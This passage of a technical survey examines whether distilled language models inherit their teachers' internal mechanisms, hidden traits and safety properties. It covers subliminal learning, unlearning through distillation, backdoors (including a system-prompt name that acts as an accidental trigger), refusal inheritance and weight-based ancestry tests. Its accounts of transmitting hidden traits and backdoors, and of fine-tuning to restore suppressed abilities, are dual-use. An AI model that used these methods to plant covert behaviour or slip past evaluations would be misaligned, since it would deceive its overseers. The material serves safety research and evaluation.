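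The swapped values are rarely so tidy in a trained network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network that takes two truth values as input. On the input (false, true), one neuron has an activation of −0.34 and the output is −1.2, which counts as false. Setting that neuron to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which counts as true. For larger networks, researchers usually test a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that give the predicted result. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats this figure as a measure of how closely an algorithm fits the network.

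The last row of the table shows the swap test's main advantage over a linear probe. A probe can find information that a network carries but never uses, like entry 5b in the earlier two-network example, whereas swapping unused information has no effect. Geiger and colleagues applied the swap test to a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences were full of words like "every", "no" and "not", and a known step-by-step procedure had generated the correct answers. BERT got 88% right and partly followed the structure of that procedure, while an older type of network got 46% right and showed no sign of the structure.

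Researchers can use the test to ask whether one algorithm describes both the teacher and the student, but it can't show how the student acquired that algorithm. The word "one" is also a problem.

### Many explanations for the same network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standard tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They counted 56 formulas of limited depth that build XOR from simpler steps, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

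The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit allowed, on average, about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. A second search started with two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to test whether the network implemented them. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

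As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second.

This kind of result is easy to get with XOR, because it has only four different inputs and many explanations can fit so few. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logical functions at once, although the number stopped falling after four functions. They also tried a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. That network is still far simpler than a language model. They accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but say that somebody would have to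 show why.

Because several formulas can fit the same network, a researcher can report a difference or a similarity between teacher and student that the evidence doesn't support. They might describe the teacher with one formula and the student with another and conclude that the two work differently, although both formulas fit both networks. Or they might fit the same formula to both and conclude that they share an algorithm, although some other formulas fit only the teacher and others fit only the student.

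One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, only useful for predicting or controlling what a network does. They cite an earlier argument over whether some interventions work by activating pathways that the network doesn't normally use. Defenders of the interventions answered that the resulting explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. That is a good answer for an engineer who wants to change one model's behaviour, but it helps less in deciding whether two models share a process, because two equally useful explanations can lead to opposite conclusions.

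The other reply is to set stricter standards for explanations. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring researchers to account for every part of the network, including the parts left out of the circuit, and in requiring explanations to pass several kinds of test.

The map that translates a network's activations into an algorithm's variables must have some limit on its complexity. Most researchers use a linear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be as complex as one likes, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. With a flexible enough map, Sutter and colleagues got a perfect score on the indirect object task (the one with Mary and John) from language models with random weights.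 These models can't do the task, so the score in effect came from the map. Linear maps avoid this problem, but they may miss information that a network stores in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

A comparison can avoid some of these problems without identifying the one true explanation. Researchers can run the same test, with the same restricted map, on the teacher, the student, an independent model and an untrained network, then check whether the student scores closer to the teacher than the independent model does. The untrained network's score shows how much of any score comes from the map.

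### Training a student on its teacher's circuit

The circuit comparisons described earlier examined finished students. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, instead tried to put the teacher's circuit into a student during training. A similar idea appeared in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which trained a network to follow a causal structure that its designers had chosen in advance. Wadhwa and colleagues took the structure from another network. Their loss is

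total loss = output loss + 0.5 × Σ (1 − CKA)

The output loss measures how far the student's answers are from the teacher's. The sum runs over pairs of attention heads, one from each model, and CKA measures how similar the activations in each pair are. A student can therefore lower its total loss by answering as the teacher does or by making its heads represent the inputs as the teacher's do.

First they had to match the student's heads to the teacher's. They ablated each relevant head, measured the model's performance, and paired each student head with the teacher head whose ablation had the most similar effect. This pairs heads by importance, which isn't necessarily the same as pairing them by function. They also measured the teacher's drop in performance from the student's starting score rather than its own. If the student scores 72% and removing a head lowers the teacher from 85% to 70%,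 that head's effect is 2 points instead of 15.

The teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students were Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion. In the entity-tracking task, a model reads which object is in which box, then names the contents of one box. In the theory-of-mind task, it reads a short story and says what a character believes, which may be out of date because something happened while the character wasn't looking. The teacher was fine-tuned separately for each task and scored 85% on entity tracking and 76% on theory of mind.

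| Student's training | Boxes, 1B | Boxes, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 72% | 55% | 58% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 75% | 78% | 60% | 63% |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 73% | 77% | 59% | 62% |
| Answers plus matched heads | 77% | 82% | 64% | 65% |
| Answers plus whole layers | 74% | 79% | 59% | 63% |
| Answers plus randomly paired heads | 58% | 63% | 49% | 49% |

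Matching heads worked better than training on answers alone in all four columns, by 2 to 5 percentage points, even though it changed only the weights of the circuit's heads. Pairing heads at random left the students worse than no training did, so the benefit depends on how the heads are paired. Matching heads was only slightly better than matching whole layers, and for the larger student on the belief task the difference could have been due to chance.

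The internal computations of the students that learned from answers alone matter more for the question of inheritance. Wadhwa and colleagues examined those of the 1B student on the box task, using prompts it had not seen in training.

| Measure | Before training | Answers only | Answers plus matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with the paired teacher heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention on the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
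| Rank correlation of heads' causal effects with the teacher's | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The jump to 0.71 is unsurprising, since the loss rewarded it directly. The other two rows are better evidence, because attention and causal effects both moved towards the teacher's even though the loss included neither. After matching, 18 of the 20 heads with the most influence on the answer belonged to the student's circuit, compared with 16 after training on answers alone. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because all 20 belonged to the circuit before any training.

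Training on answers raised the student's score by 5 to 7 points but barely made its heads more like the teacher's. If ordinary distillation generally works this way, a student can behave more like its teacher without its internal process becoming more similar. A strong match between heads, as in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, would then be more likely to come from copied weights or convergence than from imitating outputs.

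This evidence has several limits. The students could already do the task before distillation, so they may have only sharpened an existing circuit. A student starting from random weights would have to build one, and the teacher's outputs might then have more influence on which one it builds. The student in the internal check learned only from the teacher's answers, which carry less information than full probabilities, and Wadhwa and colleagues don't make clear whether it could change all its weights or just those of the circuit heads. The method of pairing heads may also have missed real resemblances, since before training paired heads had a CKA of 0.37, only slightly above the 0.30 to 0.35 of unpaired heads. Finally, all the models came from one family and no student started from random weights, so the experiments can't rule out a contribution from shared ancestry.

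### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A cleaner design would use a teacher whose mechanism is already known and train three groups of models of the same size and architecture:

- students that start from random weights and learn from the teacher's outputs
- students that start from some of the teacher's layers and learn from the same outputs
- models that start from random weights and learn from ordinary data, without the teacher

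Thakur and Khoury's small story-writing models show that the first and third groups can end up behaving almost alike. All three groups have to do the task equally well. Otherwise a difference in mechanism might only mean that one group hasn't finished learning, as with DistilGPT-2 on the task with two names. The simplest way to ensure this is to save each model at many points in training and compare the versions that solve the task by the same margin. The researcher should also fix the causal test in advance and apply it to every model, with an untrained network as the baseline.

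Each group needs many models trained from different random starts, probably more than researchers usually train. Suppose 8 of 10 students with fresh weights use the teacher's mechanism, and 4 of 10 models without a teacher do. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time even if the teacher made no difference. If the counts were 32 of 40 and 16 of 40, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

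If every independent model learns the same mechanism for the chosen task, the first and third groups will look alike regardless of the teacher's outputs. Modular addition would therefore be a good choice only if small changes in training lead to different algorithms, as Zhong and colleagues argue. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the algorithms are the same. If the teacher is 100% accurate, its hard labels are just the correct answers, so a student trained on them gets the same data as a model with no teacher and learns nothing about the teacher's mechanism. Soft labels could carry some information about it, because the formulas for the Clock and the Pizza give different logits.

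| Which models use the teacher's mechanism | What it would show |
|---|---|
| All three groups, about equally often | The task or architecture favours the mechanism, and finding it in a student says nothing about descent |
| Only students with copied layers | The mechanism passes through weights, and outputs are not enough |
| Both groups of students, but not the models without a teacher | Training on outputs is enough to produce it |
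| Copied layers most often, then fresh students, then models without a teacher | Weights and outputs both contribute |
| None of the groups | Students can match the behaviour by other means, and don't keep the mechanism even when they start with some of its weights |

The second row doesn't show whether copied layers keep the mechanism by themselves or only because training on the teacher's outputs continues to reinforce it. A fourth group, which starts from the teacher's layers but trains on ordinary data, would separate these possibilities.

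The third row could also mislead because soft labels might steer any student toward a particular mechanism, whichever one its teacher uses. To check this, the researcher could train two sets of teachers that solve the task equally well by different mechanisms, and give each set its own students with fresh weights. If the students in each set mostly learn their own teacher's mechanism, it must have reached them through the teacher's outputs, which are all they received from it. If all the students learn the same mechanism, half of them will match their teachers without having inherited the mechanism from them.

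## Hidden traits that pass through a teacher's outputs, and properties that stay behind

A teacher's outputs can pass a hidden preference to a student. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a copy of the original model on those lists, the copy began to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning. An experiment with three groups of models could show whether outputs alone can also pass on a mechanism.

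### How numbers pass on a preference

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely repeated the original procedure with openly available models. It has five steps:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the whole conversation) telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
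3. Discard every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and collect 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune the student, which is the same model without the system prompt, on these replies.
5. Ask the student 50 questions like "What is your favorite animal?" 100 times each, and count the answers that mention cats.

Training on any numbers might change how a model answers, so researchers often train a control student on numbers that the same model generated when it didn't have the preference.

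The size of the effect varies widely. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) got students based on Llama 3.1 to name the chosen animal in almost every answer, while Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues also transferred traits through code and written reasoning after filtering out references to the trait.

In all these experiments, the student's and teacher's weights descend from the same model, and the student trains on the teacher's outputs. Cloud and colleagues' theorem suggests why the combination matters.

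### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ_T as it acquires a trait. Let J be the table of slopes showing how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

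Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

where η is the size of the step. The dot product of the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The squared length is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs used for training. The argument holds even if those outputs are unrelated to the trait.

An invented model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Its score for a certain number is a + 2b, and its score for owls is b. The teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Training the teacher to favor owls raises its b to 1, which also raises its number score to 2. The student then trains only to match that number score. Because b affects the number score twice as strongly as a does, training moves b twice as far, and the student reaches a score of 2 when a is 0.4 and b is 0.8. Its owl score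 is therefore also 0.8, even though it trained on no examples about owls.

A model with different starting weights would have different slopes. If its number score were a − 2b, the same training would set a to 0.4 and b to −0.8, and the model's preference for owls would be weaker than before.

The theorem applies only to a teacher whose weights have changed, so it doesn't cover one that was merely given a system prompt. Cloud and colleagues also used fine-tuned teachers, which fit the theorem better. The theorem is also limited to the first update. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local statement that doesn't guarantee later updates will still point towards the teacher.

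*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined the later steps of training in a small network for handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher was trained to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match its three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits on average, although its training included none.

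The student's training steps were almost perpendicular to the direction that would improve digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. But the similarity was positive in 78% of the steps, and this small bias added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, the rate for guessing, but the student still matched the three extra outputs as well as before. Two students can therefore match their teacher equally well on the training outputs even though only one of them has the teacher's hidden ability.

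Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, found that even in this kind of network the student doesn't need all of the teacher's initial weights. They gave the student's hidden layers new random weights and kept only the teacher's output weights, both for the digits and for the extra outputs. With enough extra outputs, the student still learned to recognise digits, even when it had a different architecture. When they gave the digit outputs new random weights instead, the student did no better than guessing.

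The identifiability theorem for last-layer vectors helps explain this. A student that matches its teacher's outputs normally matches the teacher's final vectors only up to a linear transformation. If the student also shares the teacher's output weights and there are enough of them, that transformation can only be the identity, so the student has to reproduce the teacher's exact vectors. The shared digit weights can then turn those vectors into digit predictions. In a language model, the same output weights produce both numbers and animal names, so there is no separate set of extra outputs.

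### Transfer between different models

Scientific American reported that subliminal learning in the original study worked only between very similar networks, such as separately fine-tuned versions of one base model. Students built on a different base model did not acquire the teacher's trait. If this were true in general, subliminal learning would be a good test of whether a teacher and student descend from the same weights.

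Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that this is not a general rule. They used two families of open research models, Pythia and OLMo, which include models that differ only in their initial random weights or in their training data. They found that some Pythia models released as having different initial weights did not have them, and retrained two models as replacements.

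For each kind of pair, the researchers trained thousands of students with different training settings. Each student had a control, trained in the same way on numbers from a teacher without the preference. A student counted as a success only if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The gain is the student's probability minus that of its own control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in points | Gain exceeded by the top 5% of those, in points |
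|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86.1 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 30.2 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 | 8.1 |
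| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 7.6 |

Tang and colleagues chose this rule because transfer between different models is rare and an average over all runs could hide it. Between Pythia models that shared only their corpus and design, 5,010 students beat every control. When the researchers randomly shuffled the treated and control labels, the count exceeded 586 only 5% of the time. So the transfer is real and doesn't require shared initial weights, data or architecture.

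The rule also makes the typical effect look larger than it is, because the median gain of 0.8 points leaves out the 81% of students that failed to beat every control. The required level varies between rows with the highest control in each group, so small differences between the medians mean little. Pythia students often needed long training to show the strongest transfer between different models, and this made them somewhat worse at ordinary text.

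Shared initial weights helped a great deal in Pythia but not in OLMo, where the median was 2.1 points with them and 2.5 with nothing shared. This is possibly because the Pythia models trained on the same data in a different order, while the OLMo models trained on different data and may have moved further apart. In both families, the large gains came mainly from pairs where the teacher and student were the same finished model.

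Tang and colleagues got different results using soft labels with on-policy distillation. Preferences passed between models in every condition they tested, and students did not consistently acquire more from teachers that shared their base model. In 13 of 30 pairs of different base models, the student acquired more from a teacher built on the other model than from one built on its own.

Much of this transfer was easier to explain than transfer through numbers. Even when no text mentions bears, a teacher with a preference for bears can give "bear" a higher probability at each position in the text, and the student can learn that directly. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding 43 tokens for animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer. In a similar test from a small Pythia model to a larger one, almost no transfer remained.

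*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transferring positive attitudes toward New York City, Ronald Reagan and Stalin between model families through ordinary-looking text. But Tang and colleagues point out that such text can carry more meaning than numbers can. A student may pick up a faint attitude from the wording, as a human reader might, without any shared weights.

### What carries the signal

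Researchers disagree about what in the numbers carries a preference. Zur and colleagues proposed early on that certain tokens are entangled, so raising the probability of "087" also raises that of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues later found that students still acquired the preference when they trained only on tokens without such links.

Schrodi and colleagues instead traced most of the signal to divergence tokens, the points where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. After "412," for instance, a teacher that loves cats might write 533 and one that loves owls 538. According to Brockers and colleagues, only about 5% of tokens are divergence tokens. Leaving them out of training removes most of the effect.

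This narrows down where in the data to look, but doesn't identify the pattern the student learns. The student may simply learn how often the teacher uses each number. To test this, Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's replies. They then took a set of ordinary replies and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, which removed any connection between a number and its neighbours or the prompt. Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer, but OLMo students showed only 5% to 36%.

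In earlier experiments on larger, instruction-tuned models, shuffling the numbers among a teacher's replies greatly reduced transfer. The frequencies of the numbers may therefore matter more in some models than in others, while the rest of the signal depends on their order and context.

#### What changes inside the student

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studies what the student learns. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The paper measures the average change that a system prompt about cats causes in the teacher's activations and treats this as the teacher's steering vector. It also measures the average change in the student's activations caused by training on the numbers the teacher generated.

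The teacher's vector and the student's vector pointed in similar directions. When Blank and colleagues removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a model with no system prompt, the numbers it wrote did pass the preference on. Undoing the trained student's change along its own vector removed over half of the acquired behaviour.

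This account also explains why transfer between models is usually weak. Adding a vector for cats makes a model talk about cats, as a suitable vector would in any model. It also shifts which numbers the model chooses, but that shift depends on the model's particular internals. Blank and colleagues tested whether steering a model helps it predict another model's numbers. Steering usually helped a model predict its own numbers, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's.

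Hadley and Gultepe also argue that the signal has no meaning outside the model. If it did, a cat-loving teacher might, for example, write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken any meaningful association, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They conclude that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal, so teacher and student must begin with the same weights. The results of Tang and colleagues show that the same starting weights are not always necessary.

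The two studies disagree about students whose teachers had system prompts. Hadley and Gultepe found a clear steering vector only in students whose teachers they had steered directly. They also failed to learn a steering vector from numbers generated by a teacher with a system prompt. The studies may disagree partly because they compared students with different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe used one based on the request "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the change caused by the system prompt itself.

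#### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues describe subliminal learning as an artifact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. But the post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that, with an adjusted learning rate and enough data, the effect occurs with additions of any size and with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues also found it in Pythia with full fine-tuning.

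*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that experiments with numbers usually need tens of thousands of examples. Training with soft labels can require far fewer. Tang and colleagues reused a few hundred text samples repeatedly and got about 90% of the transfer they saw with 20,000.

### What strong transfer says about ancestry

An investigator who can fine-tune two models could use subliminal learning to test whether they are related. They would give one model a preference, train the other on numbers the first generates, and measure how much the other's preference for the same thing increases. In the Pythia results, about 48% of same-model runs beat every control and gained at least 35.3 points. Among models that shared neither initial weights nor data order, only about 1% of runs beat every control and gained at least 9.4 points. A gain of 35 points would therefore multiply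 by roughly 50 or more the odds that the two are the same model rather than an unrelated pair of this kind.

That is strong evidence but not proof, because one student gained 61.1 points from a Pythia teacher with different initial weights and data order. The thousands of runs also come from a small number of models trained with many settings, so they don't show how much transfer would vary among other unrelated models. An investigator would need controls from the same families as the models in question.

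Weak transfer is poor evidence that two models are unrelated. Some traits fail to pass even between identical copies. Blank and colleagues found no transfer of a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and steering the original model towards these animals did not work either. A model's stage of training matters too. In Tang and colleagues' soft-label experiments with Pythia, a version saved after 2,000 training steps acquired almost nothing from much later versions, including its direct descendants, although the later versions did acquire a preference from it.

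A trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student, which makes it harder to find in the student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for colours, animals, cities and other things, then measured how much the student's preference for each possible answer rose. In 75% of cases, it rose more for some other answer than for the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

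The student may also acquire the topic of the teacher's trait without the teacher's attitude towards it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. Students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, and students of the cat-hating teacher did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for some other traits. Students whose teacher loved the colour crimson chose it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% when the teacher hated it.

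An investigator who looked only for the teacher's exact preference could miss a real student, or mistake an independent model with the same preference for one. When both models' weights are available, comparing them directly is a simpler test of weight ancestry than trying to pass a preference from one model to the other.

### Knowledge that distillation leaves behind

Distillation can also leave hidden properties behind. The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, where developers try to remove an unwanted ability from a trained model. Most methods only suppress the ability, and a little further training brings it back.

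Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether perfect behaviour is enough to show that a model has lost an ability. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

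Both students matched the oracle closely, with a KL divergence that approached zero. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean text. The student that began as the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the student with fresh weights and the oracle, which both learned it at about the same speed. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the unwanted abilities were multiplication and division.

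The fast learner's hidden knowledge of Korean was left over from its own starting weights rather than passed on by its teacher, the oracle, which had never learned Korean. Learning to imitate the oracle almost perfectly did not remove this ability.

Lee and colleagues next replaced the oracle with teachers that had learned the unwanted ability and then undergone ordinary unlearning. These teachers relearned the ability quickly. Students trained from random weights on the teachers' outputs behaved similarly but relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The method worked less well when the original unlearning was poor. One arithmetic teacher still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right and had lost much of its ability to add and subtract. Its student was less resistant to relearning.

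This seems to conflict with subliminal learning, in which hidden properties pass to the student. Different starting weights may explain much of the apparent conflict. In a typical subliminal learning experiment, the student starts as a copy of the model behind the teacher. It already has a representation of owls, so a small weight update in the right direction can change its preference for them. A student that starts with random weights would have to learn Korean vocabulary and grammar from a teacher whose outputs reveal little of either.

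Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting points in between. Their method, called UNDO, damages the teacher's weights and then repairs them through distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + αβ × random noise

α sets how much of the teacher remains, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α near 0, the student starts almost as a copy of its teacher. If α and β are both 1, it starts from random weights. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose steadily with α, but for arithmetic the improvement became meaningful only when α reached about 0.55. Inherited weights helped Stanton and colleagues' students imitate their teachers, but in UNDO they are also a drawback because they preserve abilities that don't show in the teacher's outputs.

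At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from the start on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. The advantage was less clear in a more realistic test on Gemma-2-2B, which measured hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. UNDO made the model more resistant to relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by almost 5%, and other methods balanced safety and ability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the model too little, since the distillation text amounted to only 0.015% of the original training data.

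Slower relearning is also limited protection. The students with random weights had no head start, but they could still learn the unwanted ability from suitable data, as any new model could.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase. Someone may plant one by tampering with training data. Backdoors are a hard case for distillation because a teacher with one behaves normally on almost every prompt.

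The evidence on whether a student inherits its teacher's backdoors is mixed and partly indirect. Amjith and colleagues cite earlier work in which subliminal learning transferred backdoors. Lee and colleagues found that concealed knowledge did not reach students with fresh weights through outputs that hardly reflected it, which suggests that backdoors might not either. However, backdoors may differ from knowledge of a language, since a simple backdoor only needs to link a trigger to a response that the model can already produce. A student that starts from the teacher's weights may keep such a link even if no training text contains the trigger.

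Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning can create something similar by accident. They fine-tuned Qwen models on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using different system prompts, then tested these students with each prompt. The prompts did not mention wolves and differed mainly in whether they called the model Qwen or ChatGPT. The table shows how often the students mentioned wolves when asked about their favourite animal. The original model did so 8.9% of the time.

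| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

In the last row, the name ChatGPT acts as a trigger. An evaluator who tested the student only with Qwen's usual prompt would conclude that it almost never chooses wolves. These figures are for one size of LoRA addition, and the pattern was weaker with some other sizes and prompts. Still, they show that an ordinary test can miss a trait even when nobody has tried to hide it.

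### Refusals and other safeguards

A refusal is part of a model's visible behaviour, so a student can learn it like any other output if the training text includes the teacher's refusals of dangerous requests. A student trained only on the teacher's solutions to mathematics problems sees almost no refusals, so its response to a dangerous request depends mainly on its starting weights and any later safety training.

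The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style much more readily than its knowledge. A student might similarly learn the polite wording of its teacher's refusals without learning to recognise all the kinds of requests the teacher refuses. It might also refuse harmless requests that resemble the refused ones in its training examples.

Even a student that copies every refusal may not be as safe as its teacher. Lee and colleagues note that the usual safety training discourages a model from using dangerous abilities but doesn't remove them. Someone with access to the weights can fine-tune the model to use them again. If the student's starting model had more dangerous knowledge than the teacher, the two could refuse the same requests but differ in what an attacker could get from them. Other safeguards, such as filters that block requests before they reach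 the teacher, are separate from the model, so a student trained on the teacher's text doesn't inherit them.

### Whether a teacher's safety evaluation can stand for the student

A safety evaluation of the teacher can't replace one of the student, even if the two behave very similarly. Safety evaluations are often meant to find rare failures, which ordinary measures of agreement are too coarse to detect. Suppose a teacher gives a dangerous answer to 1 of 10,000 test prompts, and the student's answers match the teacher's on 99% of them. The student could give dangerous answers to all 100 prompts where the two differ, as well as to the one the teacher got wrong.

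The evaluation is more likely to carry over when the student starts from random weights and learns from a wide range of the teacher's outputs. In the Korean experiment, both students matched the oracle's visible behaviour, but only the one that started from random weights was as slow as the oracle to learn the missing language. Many commercial students are more like the other student, which started from a trained model.

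A bad result for the teacher is a useful warning about the student, especially if the two share a base model. Removing every visible reference to a harmful trait from the training text may not stop the student from acquiring it. But the trait's strength in the teacher doesn't reliably predict its strength in the student. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to love bears using invented documents. First-person documents gave teachers a stronger preference than third-person ones did, but the students of the first-person teachers acquired less of the preference.

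The student therefore needs its own evaluation. Running the same evaluation on its starting model would help show which problems distillation introduced. Testers should use the system prompts from training as well as those users will encounter, and look for the teacher's traits and related ones. If the developer plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the student on dangerous material under controlled conditions to see how quickly suppressed abilities return.

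## Testing for shared ancestry in the weights

Two networks that start from different random weights end up with unrelated weights, even if training makes them behave almost alike. For example, a hidden unit (a neuron) in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 incoming weights, and two random lists of that length typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero. Training changes both lists, but it doesn't make unit 17 of one network resemble unit 17 of the other, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary and the random starting weights largely determine which unit ends up with which role. A fine-tuned copy starts from the original's trained weights, so its unit 17 usually still resembles the original's unit 17.

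This difference gives a null hypothesis, the assumption that a statistical test tries to reject. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the null hypothesis that the two models were trained from separate random starting weights. They call such models independent even if one learned from the other's outputs, so the word has a broader meaning here than it does for behavioural controls.

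### Simulated copies

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. To estimate it directly, researchers would have to train the first model again many times from new random weights. Zhu and colleagues instead reorder the hidden units of the existing model. Developers draw every hidden unit's starting weights in the same way, and the usual training algorithms treat all units alike, so training was just as likely to produce the model with its units in any other order.

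To compare models A and B, the researchers:

1. measure how similar A's weights are to B's
2. reorder A's hidden units at random 99 times and measure how similar each reordered copy is to B
3. count the copies that are at least as similar to B as the original A is, add 1, and divide by 100

If the models are unrelated, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to fit B best, so the original order does so only 1% of the time. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, the original order should fit B far better than any random one.

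The p-value is exact, and the proof requires no assumption about how B's developer trained it. A's developer can therefore rely on a low p-value without trusting whoever supplied B. A high p-value is less informative, because the supplier could have copied A and then reordered the units.

The guarantee should extend to a distilled student that starts from fresh weights. The student's weights depend on the teacher's through the outputs it learned from, but those outputs are the same for every order of the teacher's hidden units, so they carry no information about the actual order. However well the student imitates its teacher, the test will give a p-value of 0.01 or lower only 1% of the time.

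With 99 copies the p-value can't fall below 0.01. To get lower values, Zhu and colleagues pair each hidden unit in A with a similar one in B, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. They then compute the rank correlation r between the units' positions in A and their partners' positions in B. For unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle, so with h hidden units the quantity

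t = r √((h − 2) / (1 − r²))

follows a known distribution, and the researchers need no copies. Each layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units, so a correlation of just 0.05 would give a p-value of about 1 in 13 million. A standard formula, Fisher's method, then combines the p-values of all the layers into one.

### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. Of the 210 pairs these models form, 69 share weight ancestry and 141 have separate origins. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values. The table shows pairing test results for the weights of some of these models compared with Llama 2 7B. It also gives the logarithm of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' outputs, which is more negative when the outputs are more alike.

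| Model | Shares weight ancestry with Llama 2 | Output divergence (log) | p-value from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, first generation | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
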